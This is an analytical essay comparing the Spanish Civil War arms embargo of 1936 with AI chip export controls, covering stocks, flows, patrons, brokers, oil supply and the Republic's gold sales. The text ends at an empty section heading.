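# The Spanish Civil War arms embargo as a precedent for AI chip export controls

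## What was the Spanish embargo, and what is it being compared with?

The Spanish Civil War arms embargo was a set of promises European governments made in August 1936, just after the war began, not to send weapons to either side. Twenty-seven governments eventually took part. The United States did not join, but its officials discouraged arms sales to Spain from the same month, and Congress outlawed such sales in January 1937. The embargo formally treated both sides alike, but Germany and Italy broke their promises and kept supplying the generals who had risen against the elected government. That government, which held most of the country's gold, had to buy weapons from the Soviet Union and from dealers who worked around the ban.

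Several governments now restrict sales of the processors that run artificial intelligence (AI). The Spanish case bears on how much a ban on new supply affects a country that already owns a large stock, or one that can still buy through middlemen.

### The war

Spain became a republic in April 1931, and its politics were bitter from the start. *Embargo on Arms to Spain* (Flynn and Halfond, 2023) describes a state committed to land reform and to ending the official standing of the Catholic Church, opposed by the army and the monarchists on the right and by the anarchist unions on the left. A left-wing coalition won the election of February 1936. On 17 July garrisons in Spanish Morocco rebelled, and garrisons on the mainland followed over the next few days. The generals wanted a quick coup, but it only partly succeeded. They gained Seville, Galicia, Navarre and much of Castile, while the government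 kept Madrid, Barcelona, Valencia and Bilbao. The elected government and its forces were called the Republic, or the loyalists. The forces that rose against them were called the Rebels, though they called themselves Nationalists, and General Francisco Franco led them from the autumn of 1936.

According to the Virtual Museum of the Spanish Civil War's *International Context*, Spain made so few arms and relied so heavily on imported oil that the war would have been short without foreign help. Both sides therefore sought that help within days.

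The Rebels' best troops crossed from Morocco in the late summer, marched on Madrid, reached it in November 1936 and failed to take it. In 1937 they turned north and conquered the Basque Country and Asturias, with their steelworks and coal. The Republic attacked at Brunete and Belchite that summer and at Teruel in the winter, but lost most of what it gained. In April 1938 the Rebels reached the Mediterranean and cut the Republic in two. The Republic's last major offensive, across the river Ebro in July, ended in retreat in November. Catalonia fell early in 1939, Britain and France recognised Franco's government on 27 February, and by the end of March Franco controlled the whole country. Historians still argue about how much of this was due to the embargo.

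### AI chips, and four terms for thinking about an embargo

An AI chip is a processor built to train and run AI models. A model consists of a collection of numbers, often many billions. Training means adjusting those numbers repeatedly, using huge quantities of text, images or other data, and running the model means multiplying through them each time a user asks for something. The arithmetic is simple, but there is an enormous amount of it, and an AI chip does thousands of these multiplications at once where an ordinary processor does a few. The best-known examples are the data-centre chips of the American company Nvidia. A leading developer connects tens of thousands of them or more.

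Compute is the total calculating capacity of a set of AI chips. It depends on the chips' speed as well as their number, so a count of chips is more misleading than a count of rifles. For example, a thousand chips made in 2026 provide many times the compute of a thousand made in 2020.

An export control forbids selling listed goods to certain buyers or places without a government licence. The United States has applied one to its most advanced AI chips since October 2022, with China as the main target. The 1936 embargo was cruder, with no approved buyers in Spain and no named enemy.

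Four terms help compare the two cases. The first is the stock, meaning what a side already holds when an embargo begins. Most of the Spanish navy stayed with the Republic in July 1936, and its ships blockaded the Strait of Gibraltar against the Rebel troops in Morocco. No export ban could take those ships away. For AI, the stock is the chips already at work in a country's data centres, which the industry calls the installed base.

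The flow is the new supply that arrives each month or year. American consuls saw some of it arrive, according to summaries in the U.S. State Department's *List of Papers* for 1936. On 12 August the consul at Seville, in Rebel territory, reported the arrival of German and Italian military planes with their pilots. On 29 August, five days after Germany formally joined the embargo, the vice-consul at Vigo reported Italian planes and two German ships, whose cargo he listed, in quotation marks, as "pineapples and grapes".

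A patron is a government that supplies one side as a matter of policy, often on credit. Germany was a patron of the Rebels, who by the summer of 1937 owed it 150 million Reichsmarks. The Republic had patrons too. On 20 August 1936 the Mexican foreign minister told the American ambassador that Mexico was sending munitions from its own factories, and that autumn the Soviet Union became the Republic's main patron.

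A broker is a commercial intermediary who buys under a false or incomplete account of the final user, and charges for the risk. The trade had many brokers, and the U.S. State Department telegram *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in France (Wilson)* describes one of them. In November 1936 Miles Sherover, acting for the Spanish government, contracted with the Bellanca Aircraft Corporation for 20 single-engine planes and paid with money from the Spanish embassy in Washington. Bellanca had built none of them when the American ban became law in January 1937. In March Sherover's company registered as an arms exporter, and he named Air France as the buyer, with delivery from New York to Le Havre.

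The same good can count under more than one of these terms. A German bomber that landed in Seville in August was part of the flow, and by September it was part of the Rebels' stock. The difference matters because stocks shrink as crews crash planes and fire shells, so a side that receives nothing new weakens at the rate of its losses. AI chips are not lost in combat like this, but an old chip loses relative value as better ones appear, even if it still works.

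### What the governments promised

The proposal for a general ban came from France. Its prime minister, Léon Blum, led a left-wing coalition much like the Spanish one, and his first instinct was to help the Spanish government. Some French aircraft that Madrid had ordered before the war arrived. But Blum's cabinet was divided, the British were hostile to the idea, and by 27 July the American ambassador in Paris was reporting that France had decided not to send arms. In early August France proposed to Britain and Italy, then to Germany, the Soviet Union, Portugal and others, that they all stay out of the war. On 6 August the French foreign minister told the American embassy of proof that Italy and Germany were already helping the Rebels. France still had a draft declaration ready the next day, and by 9 August it had suspended its own exports without waiting for the other countries.

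Merkatz (1938), in *Dokumente zur Politik der Nichteinmischung in Spanien*, annotated the resulting notes for a German journal of international law. The commentary is not neutral (its footnotes call the Republic "Red Spanish"), but the article reproduces the documents in their original languages, and they show how the agreement came together.

| Government | Date of its note (1936) | Conditions and reservations |
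|---|---|---|
| France | 15 August | Would apply the ban once Britain, Germany, Italy, Portugal and the Soviet Union had joined |
| Britain | 15 August | Same kind of condition; warned that it could not fully stop arms in transit through British ports |
| Italy | 21 August | Same kind of condition; wanted the ban to cover volunteers and public collections of money |
| Portugal | 21 August | Long list of reservations, including freedom to act against regimes of "social subversion" in Spain |
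| Soviet Union | 23 August | Would apply the ban once Italy, Germany and Portugal had joined |
| Germany | 24 August | Applied the ban at once; on 17 August it had first demanded the release of a German plane held in Madrid |

The core text was nearly the same in every note. Each government banned the direct or indirect export, re-export and transit of arms, munitions and war material to Spain, its possessions and the Spanish zone of Morocco. The ban included warships and aircraft, whole or in parts. It also applied to contracts already under way, which hurt the side that had been placing orders as a government before July. Each government promised to keep the others informed of the steps it took.

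Nearly every government's promise depended on the others', so the last accession, Germany's, mattered most. Some governments acted without waiting for it. Britain revoked all its licences for arms exports to Spain on 19 August, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *From August 3 to September 3* (1936), a survey of the month's events. The survey calls it encouraging that states with such divergent sympathies had all "finally" come into line, and judges that the embargo was "very generally in effect" by the end of August. The consuls' reports from Seville and Vigo date from the same four weeks.

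The Non-Intervention Agreement was a set of parallel declarations, not a treaty that the parties negotiated and signed. Portugal, which openly sympathised with the Rebels, argued in a note of 1 September that each state had made an independent decision, subject to its own reservations, and kept the right to judge its own compliance. This reading of the documents was self-serving but is hard to fault. The notes set no penalty for breach. The strongest remedy in them was Portugal's, which was to treat its promise as void if another party let volunteers enlist or allowed public collections for the war.

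The ban also did not cover oil, lorries, money or men. Each government seems to have favoured a ban on volunteers most when its own side had enough of them. Germany, Italy and Portugal asked from the beginning for a ban on volunteers and fund-raising, but France and Britain declined. Finch (1937), in *The United States and the Spanish Civil War*, an editorial comment in an American law journal, attributed this to popular sympathy in France for the Spanish left, and concluded that there had been "but slight real agreement" between the two groups of powers. By December, with foreigners arriving on both sides, Britain and France had changed their minds and pressed for a ban on volunteers from early January. The Soviet Union would not agree until a system of inspection was running. On 7 January 1937 Germany replied that it was willing on certain conditions, but both Germany and Italy complained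 that a ban at that point would favour the Republic, which Germany described as already well filled with foreign fighters.

### The Committee in London and the control plan

The governments set up a committee in London to help them apply their declarations jointly, and it first met on 9 September 1936. All 27 states that had made declarations belonged to it. Switzerland did not join because it thought even this much joint action incompatible with its neutrality. Portugal stayed away until 28 September, after the others had agreed on a complaints procedure that met its objections.

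The complaints procedure, which Merkatz prints in full, helps explain why the agreement had so little force. It opens by stating that it is "much to be hoped that few, if any, complaints will be submitted". The Committee would consider a complaint only from a government that was party to the agreement and that thought the evidence raised a reasonable presumption of a breach. The chairman would then pass the complaint to the accused government and ask for the explanations needed to establish the facts. After that, the Committee would take whatever steps seemed proper to establish the facts, and the procedure provided for nothing further.

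The agreement concerned Spain, but Spain was not a party to it, so the Republic could not bring a complaint about arms reaching its enemies. It needed a member to adopt its evidence, which the Soviet Union did that autumn. The Committee also relied mainly on the accused government for evidence about the accusations against it. Finch, writing at the turn of the year, found that the Committee had only been able to exchange information about national measures, amid charges, denials and counter-charges, "while men and supplies have continued to pour into Spain".

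In early 1937 the members tried to introduce on-site inspection. Under the control plan, observers were to watch Spain's land frontiers and the ports, and the navies of Britain, France, Germany and Italy were each to patrol a zone of the coast. Germany and Italy, the Rebels' two main suppliers, took stretches of the Mediterranean shore held mostly by the Republic, and so monitored its imports. The scheme cost £898,000. Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union each paid 16 per cent, and the other 22 states shared the rest.

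Setting up the observation scheme took until April, by which time large shipments had already gone through. Portugal refused observers on its border and accepted only some staff attached to the British embassy in Lisbon. The scheme did not cover the air route, the obvious way to deliver aircraft. An estimated 42 ships escaped inspection between April and the end of July. At the end of May, Republican planes hit the German warship *Deutschland*, and German ships shelled Almería in reply. Germany and Italy suspended their part in the patrols, returned, and left again in June after another alleged attack. Portugal then ended observation on its border. On 27 August the Committee decided that the naval patrols were not worth their expense and fell back on observers in ports. It kept meeting and planning how to count and withdraw foreign volunteers, while governments made the important decisions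 elsewhere.

### The American embargo

The US Neutrality Act of 1935 obliged the president to stop arms exports to countries at war, but it applied to wars between nations, and Spain's was a civil war. The government decided to act as though it could stop the exports anyway. In a circular telegram of 7 August 1936, *The Acting Secretary of State (Phillips) to the Diplomatic And Consular Officers* (Phillips, 1936), it conceded that the neutrality law had "no application in the present situation". It then declared that it would refrain from any interference whatsoever, and said it believed American citizens were patriotically observing the same policy.

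Three days later an official of the Glenn L. Martin Company, an aircraft maker in Baltimore, asked how the State Department would view the sale of eight bombers to the Spanish government under a contract made in February, five months before the rising. The Department replied the same day by sending the company the circular with a covering letter. *Statement by the Department of State* (1936), published on 22 August, gives the text of such a letter without the manufacturer's name. In it the Department wrote that the sale "would not follow the spirit of the Government's policy". The Department had no legal ground to refuse the sale and relied on the company not to insist, but its reply had the effect of a refusal, and accounts of the affair usually call it one.

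For nearly five months nobody insisted on a licence. Then Robert Cuse, an aircraft dealer, applied and refused to be dissuaded. On 28 December 1936 the State Department granted him two licences, for planes and engines worth $2,777,000 bound for Bilbao, and the next day it telegraphed six American embassies to explain the decision. The telegram, which Finch reprinted, named Cuse and regretted this "unfortunate non-compliance". It added that most of the goods were second-hand and needed overhauling, so nothing was likely to leave for two months. Ten days later, according to General Aviation News (2009), the Spanish ship *Mar Cantábrico* left New York with eight of the planes. Cuse's company had gathered 18 for export, including an heiress's Lockheed, an industrialist's Northrop and seven discarded airliners.

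By then Congress had passed a ban, on 6 January 1937, by 81 votes to none in the Senate and 406 to 1 in the House. President Roosevelt signed it on 8 January, the day after the ship sailed. The U.S. Congress' *Joint Resolution of January 8, 1937* (1937), often called the Embargo Act, made it a crime to export arms, ammunition or implements of war to Spain, or to any other country for transshipment to Spain. It also cancelled the licences already issued, including a second exporter's licence for $4,500,000 of supplies to Valencia, which the Department had disclosed only on 5 January. Offenders faced a fine of up to $10,000, up to five years in prison, or both, whereas the European agreement had no penalty that a court could impose. In May Congress extended the general neutrality law to civil wars.

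The law's wording treated both sides equally, but critics soon said its effects did not. *The Nation*, a liberal weekly, called it "pro-fascist neutrality" on 9 January. Some opponents of the bill had asked why the ban should not also cover Germany and Italy, whose forces were fighting in the war. Flynn and Halfond note that in polls at the time most Americans sided with the Republic, but an even larger majority wanted to stay out of the war, which partly explains why Roosevelt never lifted the embargo.

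### The Republic's objection and the answer to it

The Spanish ambassador in Paris protested on 10 and 15 August 1936, before most governments had sent their notes, and Foreign Minister Julio Álvarez del Vayo took the case to the League of Nations in September. Spain argued that a recognised government may buy arms from other governments or private firms to put down a rebellion, that rebels have no such right, and that a foreign state that arms them is interfering in another country's affairs. On this argument, an agreement that treated both sides alike deprived only the government of a legal right.

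Lawyers of the time gave this considerable support. Garner (1937), in *Questions of International Law in the Spanish Civil War*, concluded that if the Spanish charges were true, German, Italian and Portuguese help to the Rebels was "unjustifiable intervention", for which those states might have to answer if the Republic survived. A legal correspondent of the *Manchester Guardian*, whose article also ran in the New Zealand press as *Spanish Struggle*, saw some reason in describing the agreement as a bargain in which one party gave up exercising a legal right in return for the other's restraint. Several governments were uneasy enough to put the point in writing when they joined. Yugoslavia declared that joining set no precedent for the idea that a government may not help a legal government, at its request, against a rebellion. Romania and Turkey made similar reservations.

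American practice pointed the same way. Finch found that presidents had used the embargoes imposed in the western hemisphere under a 1912 law only to keep arms from revolutionaries, with one exception in Mexico in 1914. In several cases the United States had sold its own surplus rifles to governments fighting a revolt. The objection is weaker, though, in that the Republic's right to buy arms did not oblige France or Britain to let them go to Madrid. The Republic could fairly say that these governments had chosen to withhold something they would normally have granted, in exchange for promises that others were breaking.

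*The International Non-Intervention Agreement and the Spanish Civil War* (Padelford, 1937) describes the British and French motive as keeping the fighting, and the ideological quarrel around it, from growing into a general European war. If France armed Madrid while Germany and Italy armed Franco, French and German crews might be shooting at each other within weeks. Blum also feared that open support for the Republic would bring civil war to France itself, and France did not want to face Germany without Britain. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, called the policy a leaky dam that was better than no dam.

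The Spectator's *Non-Intervention* defended the policy, maintaining that governments had kept the agreement far more often than they had broken it and doubting that the Rebels had gained more from the breaches than the Republic had. The first claim may be true, since most of the 27 governments had little to send. But the few that broke the agreement included some of the largest arms makers in Europe, so the claim matters less when judging how many weapons reached Spain. The policy looks less foolish than its enforcement if judged by its aim of preventing a general war, since the war in Spain did not start one. It is unclear whether one would have started without the embargo, and a general war began in September 1939 anyway.

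### The comparison

The Spanish embargo imposed the same ban on both sides, but its effect on each depended on where that side got its weapons. The Nationalists had patrons who ignored the ban. The Republic had gold and a good legal claim to buy arms, but it got fewer weapons than it should have, later and at worse prices.

In its strongest form, the argument for applying the Spanish precedent to AI chips is that export controls restrict new sales but leave states with the chips they already have. A state with a large stock can go on training and running models much as before, and may hardly notice the controls for years. A state without one has to buy through brokers, because honest sellers have left the market, and it gets fewer chips at a higher price. On this view, controls widen the existing gap between the two, and anyone trying to predict whom they will hurt should look at stocks and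 supply channels before the regulations.

The Rebels owed their advantage mainly to the flow of German and Italian deliveries, which the embargo failed to stop. The Republic did badly even though it began with the gold and most of the fleet. The value of the precedent therefore depends on whether a large stock of chips can do for its owner what those deliveries did for Franco, and whether a state that buys through brokers will be in a position at all like the Republic's.

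## Who held the stocks in 1936, and how did the rebels keep their supply?

When the rising began in July 1936, the Republic held the country's gold and most of its factories, fleet and aircraft. The Rebels' one great asset was the army in Spanish Morocco, which was separated from the mainland by sea. The Rebels started with little stock, but the embargo failed to stop their flow of new supplies. Short accounts often say instead that the embargo hurt the Republic by leaving the Rebels' stock intact, which is wrong for Spain.

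### The opening balance

Spain's gold was in the vaults of the Bank of Spain in Madrid. Martín-Aceña, Martínez Ruiz and Pons (2010), in *War and Economics*, put it at about 635 tonnes of fine gold, worth $715 million, and rank it fourth in the world, excluding the Soviet Union. Spain had built up the reserves during the First World War, when it was neutral and ran a large trade surplus. The three larger reserves were each several times the size of Spain's, which is consistent with Euronews (2026) calling Spain's unexceptional by international standards. Each side spent between $760 million and $770 million abroad in nearly three years of civil war, so the Republic began with almost enough gold to cover all its foreign spending.

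The other assets were split as follows. Historians' counts of the troops differ widely, so those figures are rough.

| | Republic | Rebels |
|---|---|---|
| Population | About 60 per cent, some 14 million people | About 40 per cent |
| Industry | Nearly all of it, in Catalonia, the Basque Country and Asturias | Almost none that could make arms |
| Farmland | The export crops of the Mediterranean coast | Large grain-growing regions |
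| Larger warships | 1 battleship, 3 cruisers, about 15 destroyers, 12 submarines | 1 battleship, 1 cruiser, 1 destroyer |
| Aircraft | Most of roughly 150, nearly all old | The rest |
| Army on the mainland | About half of some 65,000 men in barracks | About half |
| Army of Africa | None | About 25,000 men |
| Officers, including retired ones | About 4,000 | About 13,000 |

Neither column lists much for a three-year war. Military History Matters' *The Spanish Civil War in the Air Volume 1* (2026), a review of a book on the air war, lists 60 Breguet reconnaissance bombers, 20 torpedo bombers and 56 Nieuport fighters, most of them obsolescent. Virtual Museum of the Spanish Civil War's *Aviones Breguet XIX* counts about 100 Breguets and 53 fighters. It adds that the whole army had about 1,600 trucks, about ten French First World War tanks and practically no anti-aircraft guns. Either side would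 need far more within months, and Spanish factories could not supply it.

The Republic's share was also less useful than it looks. The Naval Submarine League says the Republic kept nearly all the fleet, but most naval officers sympathised with the rising, and the loyal ships were short of men who could command them. On land, the government dissolved many units because it doubted their loyalty, and it detained many officers. Trade unions and local committees took over factories and stopped the collection of taxes they thought capitalist. According to Martín-Aceña and colleagues, the Republic's tax income in the second half of 1936 was about 420 million pesetas, down from about 2,000 million in the same months of 1935.

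The Army of Africa had none of these problems. It consisted mainly of the Spanish Foreign Legion and Moroccan soldiers under Spanish officers, many of whom had fought in the colonial war of the 1920s. Nearly all of it joined the rising. Soldiers and historians rate it the best force in Spain, but in late July it was stuck in Morocco because the Republic's ships were patrolling the strait to the mainland.

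The economic historians Martín-Aceña, Martínez Ruiz and Pons (2012) suggest in *War and economics*, the journal version of their paper, that the outcome of a war "is independent of the point of departure". One war cannot support a claim that broad, and in the earlier version they note that the richer side won the American Civil War and both world wars. The Spanish case supports a narrower claim, that a lead in gold, ships and industry did not save the side that had it in a war that used up weapons faster than either side could make them.

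### Two decisions in late July

Franco, who commanded in Morocco, asked both Italy and Germany for aircraft. Mussolini hesitated. The historian Glyn Stone traces in *Italo-German Collaboration and the Spanish Civil War, 1936-1939* how Italian diplomats' reports gradually satisfied him that France, Britain and the Soviet Union did not intend to intervene. He agreed to send planes and munitions on 27 July, the same day the American ambassador in Paris reported that France would send no arms. Franco had promised the Italians a quick victory with a little outside help, and Mussolini expected a small shipment to be enough.

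Hitler decided separately from Mussolini and a day earlier. Franco's appeal reached him at the Wagner festival in Bayreuth, and he granted it on the night of 25 to 26 July against the advice of his foreign and war ministries. A special staff began at once to organise the operation, codenamed Magic Fire, a name taken from Wagner. Both dictators sent their help through Franco rather than the other rebel generals, which must have strengthened his claim to lead them.

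At first, Hitler and Mussolini acted out of fear of a communist Spain allied to a left-wing France. Stone puts this ahead of their other reasons, though Italy also wanted a stronger position in the Mediterranean. The Virtual Museum of the Spanish Civil War's *Germany* gives more weight to strategy and adds weapons tests, pilot training and raw materials as motives that grew later. The order of these motives matters less here than the fact that both governments wanted the rebels to win and were not selling aircraft for a profit.

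Germany and Italy had both decided to supply the rebels before France proposed the embargo. The governments that joined it in August were therefore asking the two countries to stop a supply that was already under way.

### The airlift

Germany sent 20 Junkers 52s, three-engined transport planes that crews could convert into bombers, along with six escort fighters and mechanics. According to *A Little World War* (Rehman, 2026), a study for a Dutch strategic institute, Germany disguised the planes as Lufthansa airliners, and the pilots, who were air force reservists, posed as civilians.

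The planes flew from Tetuan in Morocco to Seville. Each was designed for 17 passengers, but the Germans packed in up to 40 soldiers and made four or five flights a day. The reported totals differ, probably because they cover different dates and different sets of planes. Military History Matters gives 8,500 men and 100 tonnes of supplies, while Rehman gives more than 16,000 men between late July and mid-September. Another widely quoted count is 13,523 men and 270 tonnes by 11 October.

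Even by the highest figure, the airlift was small. Sixteen thousand men in about seven weeks is some 330 a day, or eight full planeloads. It mattered because a few aircraft turned 25,000 stranded soldiers into a usable army. Rehman thinks Franco would probably not have succeeded in the first stage of the war without it.

The planes also made it easier to move troops by sea. On 5 August a convoy carried 3,000 more men from Ceuta to Algeciras, along with artillery and heavy equipment that the Junkers could not lift. Italian warplanes covered the convoy. A Republican destroyer tried to stop it and failed. The Republic had more fighters than the Rebels that summer but hardly interfered with the transports.

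Germany joined the embargo on 24 August, when the planes had been flying for almost four weeks, and they kept flying for weeks afterwards. Technically, this did not break Germany's promise, which banned further exports to Spain but did not cover aircraft already there.

### From a rescue to a regular supply

Portugal gave the Rebels a land route for supplies. It stayed formally out of the war but supplied munitions, let goods cross its border and allowed thousands of its soldiers to volunteer for Franco. In August 1936 Germany sent 155 tonnes of bombs through Portugal. Within weeks the Rebels had taken almost all of western Spain, so they could soon use the whole length of the border. The only outside observers Portugal allowed there were attached to the British embassy, and it ended their work in the summer of 1937.

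By October Hitler had decided to send a complete air force unit, the Condor Legion. It was in Spain by December with about 5,000 men, including tank crews, and anti-aircraft and signals units served with it. The men wore Spanish insignia and passed as volunteers. Replacements took over after nine to twelve months and the earlier men went home, so between 16,000 and 19,000 Germans served in Spain over the war, though never more than 10,000 at once. Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, told the Nuremberg tribunal in 1946 that he had made sure there was "a continuous flow" of new people so that as many as possible gained experience.

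Italy sent many more troops than Germany. At a conference in Rome on 6 December 1936, Mussolini announced that he would commit ground troops, and within three months 50,000 Italians had arrived. About 80,000 served in all, in the so-called Corps of Volunteer Troops, and some 4,000 died. The German military intelligence chief, Admiral Canaris, attended the conference under orders not to promise the same. Hitler thought large numbers of German infantry would risk a general war, and in December the French foreign minister warned that further German troopships would lead to one. So the fear of escalation that had produced the embargo also kept Germany from sending infantry divisions, but it did not limit the aircraft Germany sent.

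Most of these supplies came by sea, past a Republican navy much larger than the Rebels' own. Alpert, in *The Spanish Civil War at Sea*, observes that a fleet in a civil war aims less to destroy the enemy than to obstruct his sea routes and blockade his ports. The Republic's fleet failed by that test. Munson, writing for an American naval forum, attributes the smaller navy's success to air power and the active support of allies. Britain and France also never granted either side belligerent rights, which allow a navy at war to search neutral ships. A Republican captain who fired on a German freighter might also have had to face a German cruiser.

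Meanwhile Italy, which backed the Rebels, attacked the Republic's supply. It transferred two submarines to Franco and lent him four more, which had Italian officers and crews but flew the Spanish flag. In August 1937 other Italian submarines, under secret orders, sank merchant ships bound for Republican ports. *Franco's Pirates* (2024), a naval history of the war, contrasts these attacks with the Rebels' "uninterrupted flow of men and materials" and argues that the war was won and lost at sea.

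### How the Rebels paid

The Rebels began with no gold or central bank reserves, and would have run out of money in the first autumn if they had depended on commercial terms. Martín-Aceña and colleagues estimate that they received Italian aid worth 8.3 billion lire ($447 million) and German aid worth 733 million Reichsmarks ($295 million). Private lenders, mostly foreign and including Portuguese banks, added only about $18 million. Stone gives a lower range for the German material, 412 to 540 million Reichsmarks. The estimate by Martín-Aceña and colleagues covers all German aid, including aid for which Spain never came to owe anything.

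Almost all of the rebels' supply came on credit. Franco's government did not have to pay before delivery, or even know the final price. Germany and Italy agreed to settle after the war, and diplomats then negotiated the totals. This put Franco in an unusually good bargaining position, because he already had the weapons, had won the war with them, and was dealing with governments that wanted his friendship.

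The Rebels paid Germany in ore. They seized nearly 60 per cent of the pyrites, an ore rich in sulphur, that the British-owned Rio Tinto mines produced during the war, and sent it to Germany along with ore from other mines. Germany set up two trading companies to handle the exchange, one of them jointly with the Rebels, and Hitler said in a public speech in June 1937 that he wanted Spanish ore. In effect, the Rebels paid with resources they were about to conquer. Their conquest of the north in 1937 also gave them a good part of the industry the Republic had held at the start of the war.

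### Oil, trucks and bombs

The embargo did not cover fuel. Franco's patrons, Germany and Italy, had none to spare, so his planes and lorries depended on a world oil trade controlled by a small number of American, British, Dutch and Soviet companies.

Franco got his oil from the American company Texaco. Its chief executive, Torkild Rieber, was a Norwegian-born admirer of the Rebels who visited their territory twice and met Franco. Rieber worked in the Chrysler Building in New York, according to Hochschild's *The Untold Story of the Texaco Oil Tycoon Who Loved Fascism*. The Virtual Museum of the Spanish Civil War's *Texaco and Ford* reports that Texaco sold the Rebels more than 3.5 million tons of petroleum products, worth $20 million, on credit and without charging for freight. Accounts of the war commonly say this was more than twice the tonnage the Republic imported.

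The two figures are hard to reconcile. Twenty million dollars for 3.5 million tons is less than $6 a ton, or under 80 cents a barrel, when American crude sold for a little over a dollar at the well. Either the discount was very deep, or the tonnage includes other companies' sales, as some accounts suggest. In both cases, the Rebels clearly depended on the American oil trade.

The American ban of January 1937 covered arms but not fuel, so selling oil to the rebels was legal. According to *Fueling Fascism*, Democracy Now!'s interview with Hochschild, Texaco broke the law by selling on credit and using American ships. Congress did not apply the general neutrality law to civil wars until May 1937. Texaco's tankers sailed with papers for Belgian or Dutch ports, and their captains received new orders at sea. President Roosevelt summoned Rieber and the company paid a fine, but the deliveries continued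 to the end of the war.

Rieber also told his Paris office to pass on to the rebels the routes of tankers carrying other companies' oil to the Republic. The Canadian magazine Corporate Knights, drawing on documents that the Spanish scholar Guillem Martínez Molinos found in government archives, counts more than 50 such messages and at least two ships sunk as a direct result. Rieber's private company used a broker's methods, false papers and a change of course at sea, but it behaved like a patron, carrying the risk itself and charging nothing for it, because its chief executive wanted Franco to win.

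Ford, General Motors and Studebaker supplied more than 10,000 trucks, also on credit. The entire Spanish army had owned about 1,600 in 1936. The American ban did cover bombs, but Rehman reports that the chemical company DuPont got around it by selling them through Germany, and that the Condor Legion then dropped them in Spain. The nominal buyer was Germany, to which American firms could lawfully sell.

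Adding oil to the embargo would probably have hurt the Rebels more than any other extension. The governments that wrote the agreement left it out, although it was the one war good whose supply they could largely have controlled themselves. The oil companies were mainly in countries that took the embargo seriously, tankers were easy to count, and Germany and Italy had no substitute. An oil ban would have hit the Republic too, but the Soviet Union exported oil and was already supplying the Republic with arms.

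### Why a patron is worth more than a broker

A broker's price has to cover false papers, the risk that customs officers seize the cargo, and his profit, and he usually wants money before he delivers. If the law changes before delivery, the buyer may get nothing. Miles Sherover, for example, ordered 20 Bellanca planes, and none had been built when the American ban became law. When the supplier is a patron government, that government bears the risk, and it can order its factories to deliver and its officials to let the shipments through.

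A patron makes demands other than money, but a client with two patrons can limit those demands. In January 1937 General Faupel, the German envoy to Franco, warned Berlin that Italy's larger commitment would make the Rebels less dependent on Germany. Germany and Italy each hoped to tie Spain closely to itself, so each had a reason not to let the other give more.

Regular delivery was the Rebels' greatest advantage, and it continued despite friction with Italy and Germany. Stone's account of 1937 and 1938 consists largely of threats that were not carried out. Mussolini, furious at Franco's slow advance, told the German foreign minister in May 1937 that he would soon warn Franco that Italian troops would leave unless the war went faster, but the troops stayed. In February 1938 he ordered his forces to stand down until Franco explained his plans, and within weeks they were taking part in an offensive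 with nearly 1,000 German and Italian aircraft. That spring Hitler wanted his airmen back, partly to build up the air force in newly annexed Austria. His foreign ministry answered that Franco and the rest of the world would see a withdrawal as "a political retreat", and in June he agreed to re-equip the Condor Legion instead. A government that has openly backed a side has more to lose from that side's defeat than a broker, who loses only a customer.

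The quality of the Rebels' weapons also improved, but for some months the Soviet Union sent the Republic better machines than Germany and Italy sent the Rebels. The first German and Italian fighters were inferior to the Soviet I-16s that reached the Republic in late 1936, and the small German Panzer I tank, which had only machine guns, was outgunned by the Soviet T-26 with its 45 mm cannon. Germany responded by equipping the Condor Legion with its newest aircraft, including the Messerschmitt 109 fighter, because it wanted to see how they performed. Arms brokers have no such reason to sell the latest models, and the French aircraft that the Republic bought in the summer of 1936 were already out of date.

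Weapons also need crews, training and spare parts after they arrive. Germany and Italy sent crews, and German officers trained thousands of Rebel officers. Spare parts are harder to trace in the record, but the lists of aircraft make the difference between the two sides clear. The Republic's air force flew more than 60 types, including trainers and converted airliners, from French, British, American, Dutch, Czech and Soviet factories. A mechanic who needed a part for one of these had to find a dealer willing to sell it. The Germans also flew many types in Spain, 27 in all, but they had German mechanics and factories that were still producing and willing to ship.

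A patron's supply is limited because the patron decides how much to send and when. After the Munich settlement of September 1938, Germany and Italy agreed to ship nothing more until Franco had satisfied them about how he would win. They also wanted Spain to depend closely on them after his victory. They then restored their units to full strength, but Hitler refused a request to triple the Condor Legion. The arms Germany sent late that year helped Franco take Catalonia.

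## How did the Republic buy arms, and what did it pay?

Unlike the Rebels, the Republic could pay for arms but had no reliable supplier. Between July 1936 and the spring of 1938 it sold nearly all its gold and used the money to buy arms, food and raw materials. The arms came from the Soviet Union and, through brokers, from anyone else who would sell.

### Where the gold went

In late July 1936 a government aircraft carried the first gold to Paris to pay for French planes. By March 1937 the Bank of France had bought 193 tonnes for about $196 million. Nearly all of Spain's reserve was coin, which contains other metals, so the 193 tonnes held 174 tonnes of pure gold.

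Most of the rest of the gold went to Moscow. On 13 September a secret decree allowed the finance minister, Juan Negrín, to move the reserve out of Madrid, and trains took it to the naval base at Cartagena. On 15 October the prime minister, Francisco Largo Caballero, asked the Soviet ambassador whether Moscow would accept part of it on deposit. Soviet tank crews then drove 7,800 boxes to the docks over three nights, and four ships sailed for Odessa on 25 October. Officials in Moscow finished counting the gold in January 1937 and signed a receipt for 510 tonnes, worth $518 million.

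Historians still argue about why the Republic sent its gold to Moscow. *The Enigma of the Spanish Civil War*, a thesis by Fernandez (2002), stresses the banks. French banks delayed releasing the Republic's money or froze its accounts, and banks in Paris, London and New York refused its business and leaked its transactions to the press. Martín-Aceña and colleagues reply that the finance ministry never considered alternatives such as Zurich or New York, and that the Bank of France bought Spanish gold throughout without difficulty. Both accounts can be right, because selling gold to a central bank is easier than getting a commercial bank to pay an arms dealer quietly. The Republic also had reason to fear that a Western government might block its gold, since French courts held another 40 tonnes of Spanish gold during the war and France handed it to Franco afterwards.

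The Soviet Union could offer the Republic a bank that kept its transactions secret. Between February 1937 and April 1938, Negrín signed 19 orders to sell gold from the deposit in Moscow, which brought in about $470 million. The Soviet government kept $132 million of this for its own supplies and sent the rest, more than two-thirds of the total, to a Soviet-owned bank in Paris, the Banque Commerciale pour l'Europe du Nord. The Republic's agents used this money to pay for goods in Brussels, Prague, Warsaw, New York and elsewhere, although historians have found no full record of what it bought.

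### What the Soviet Union sent

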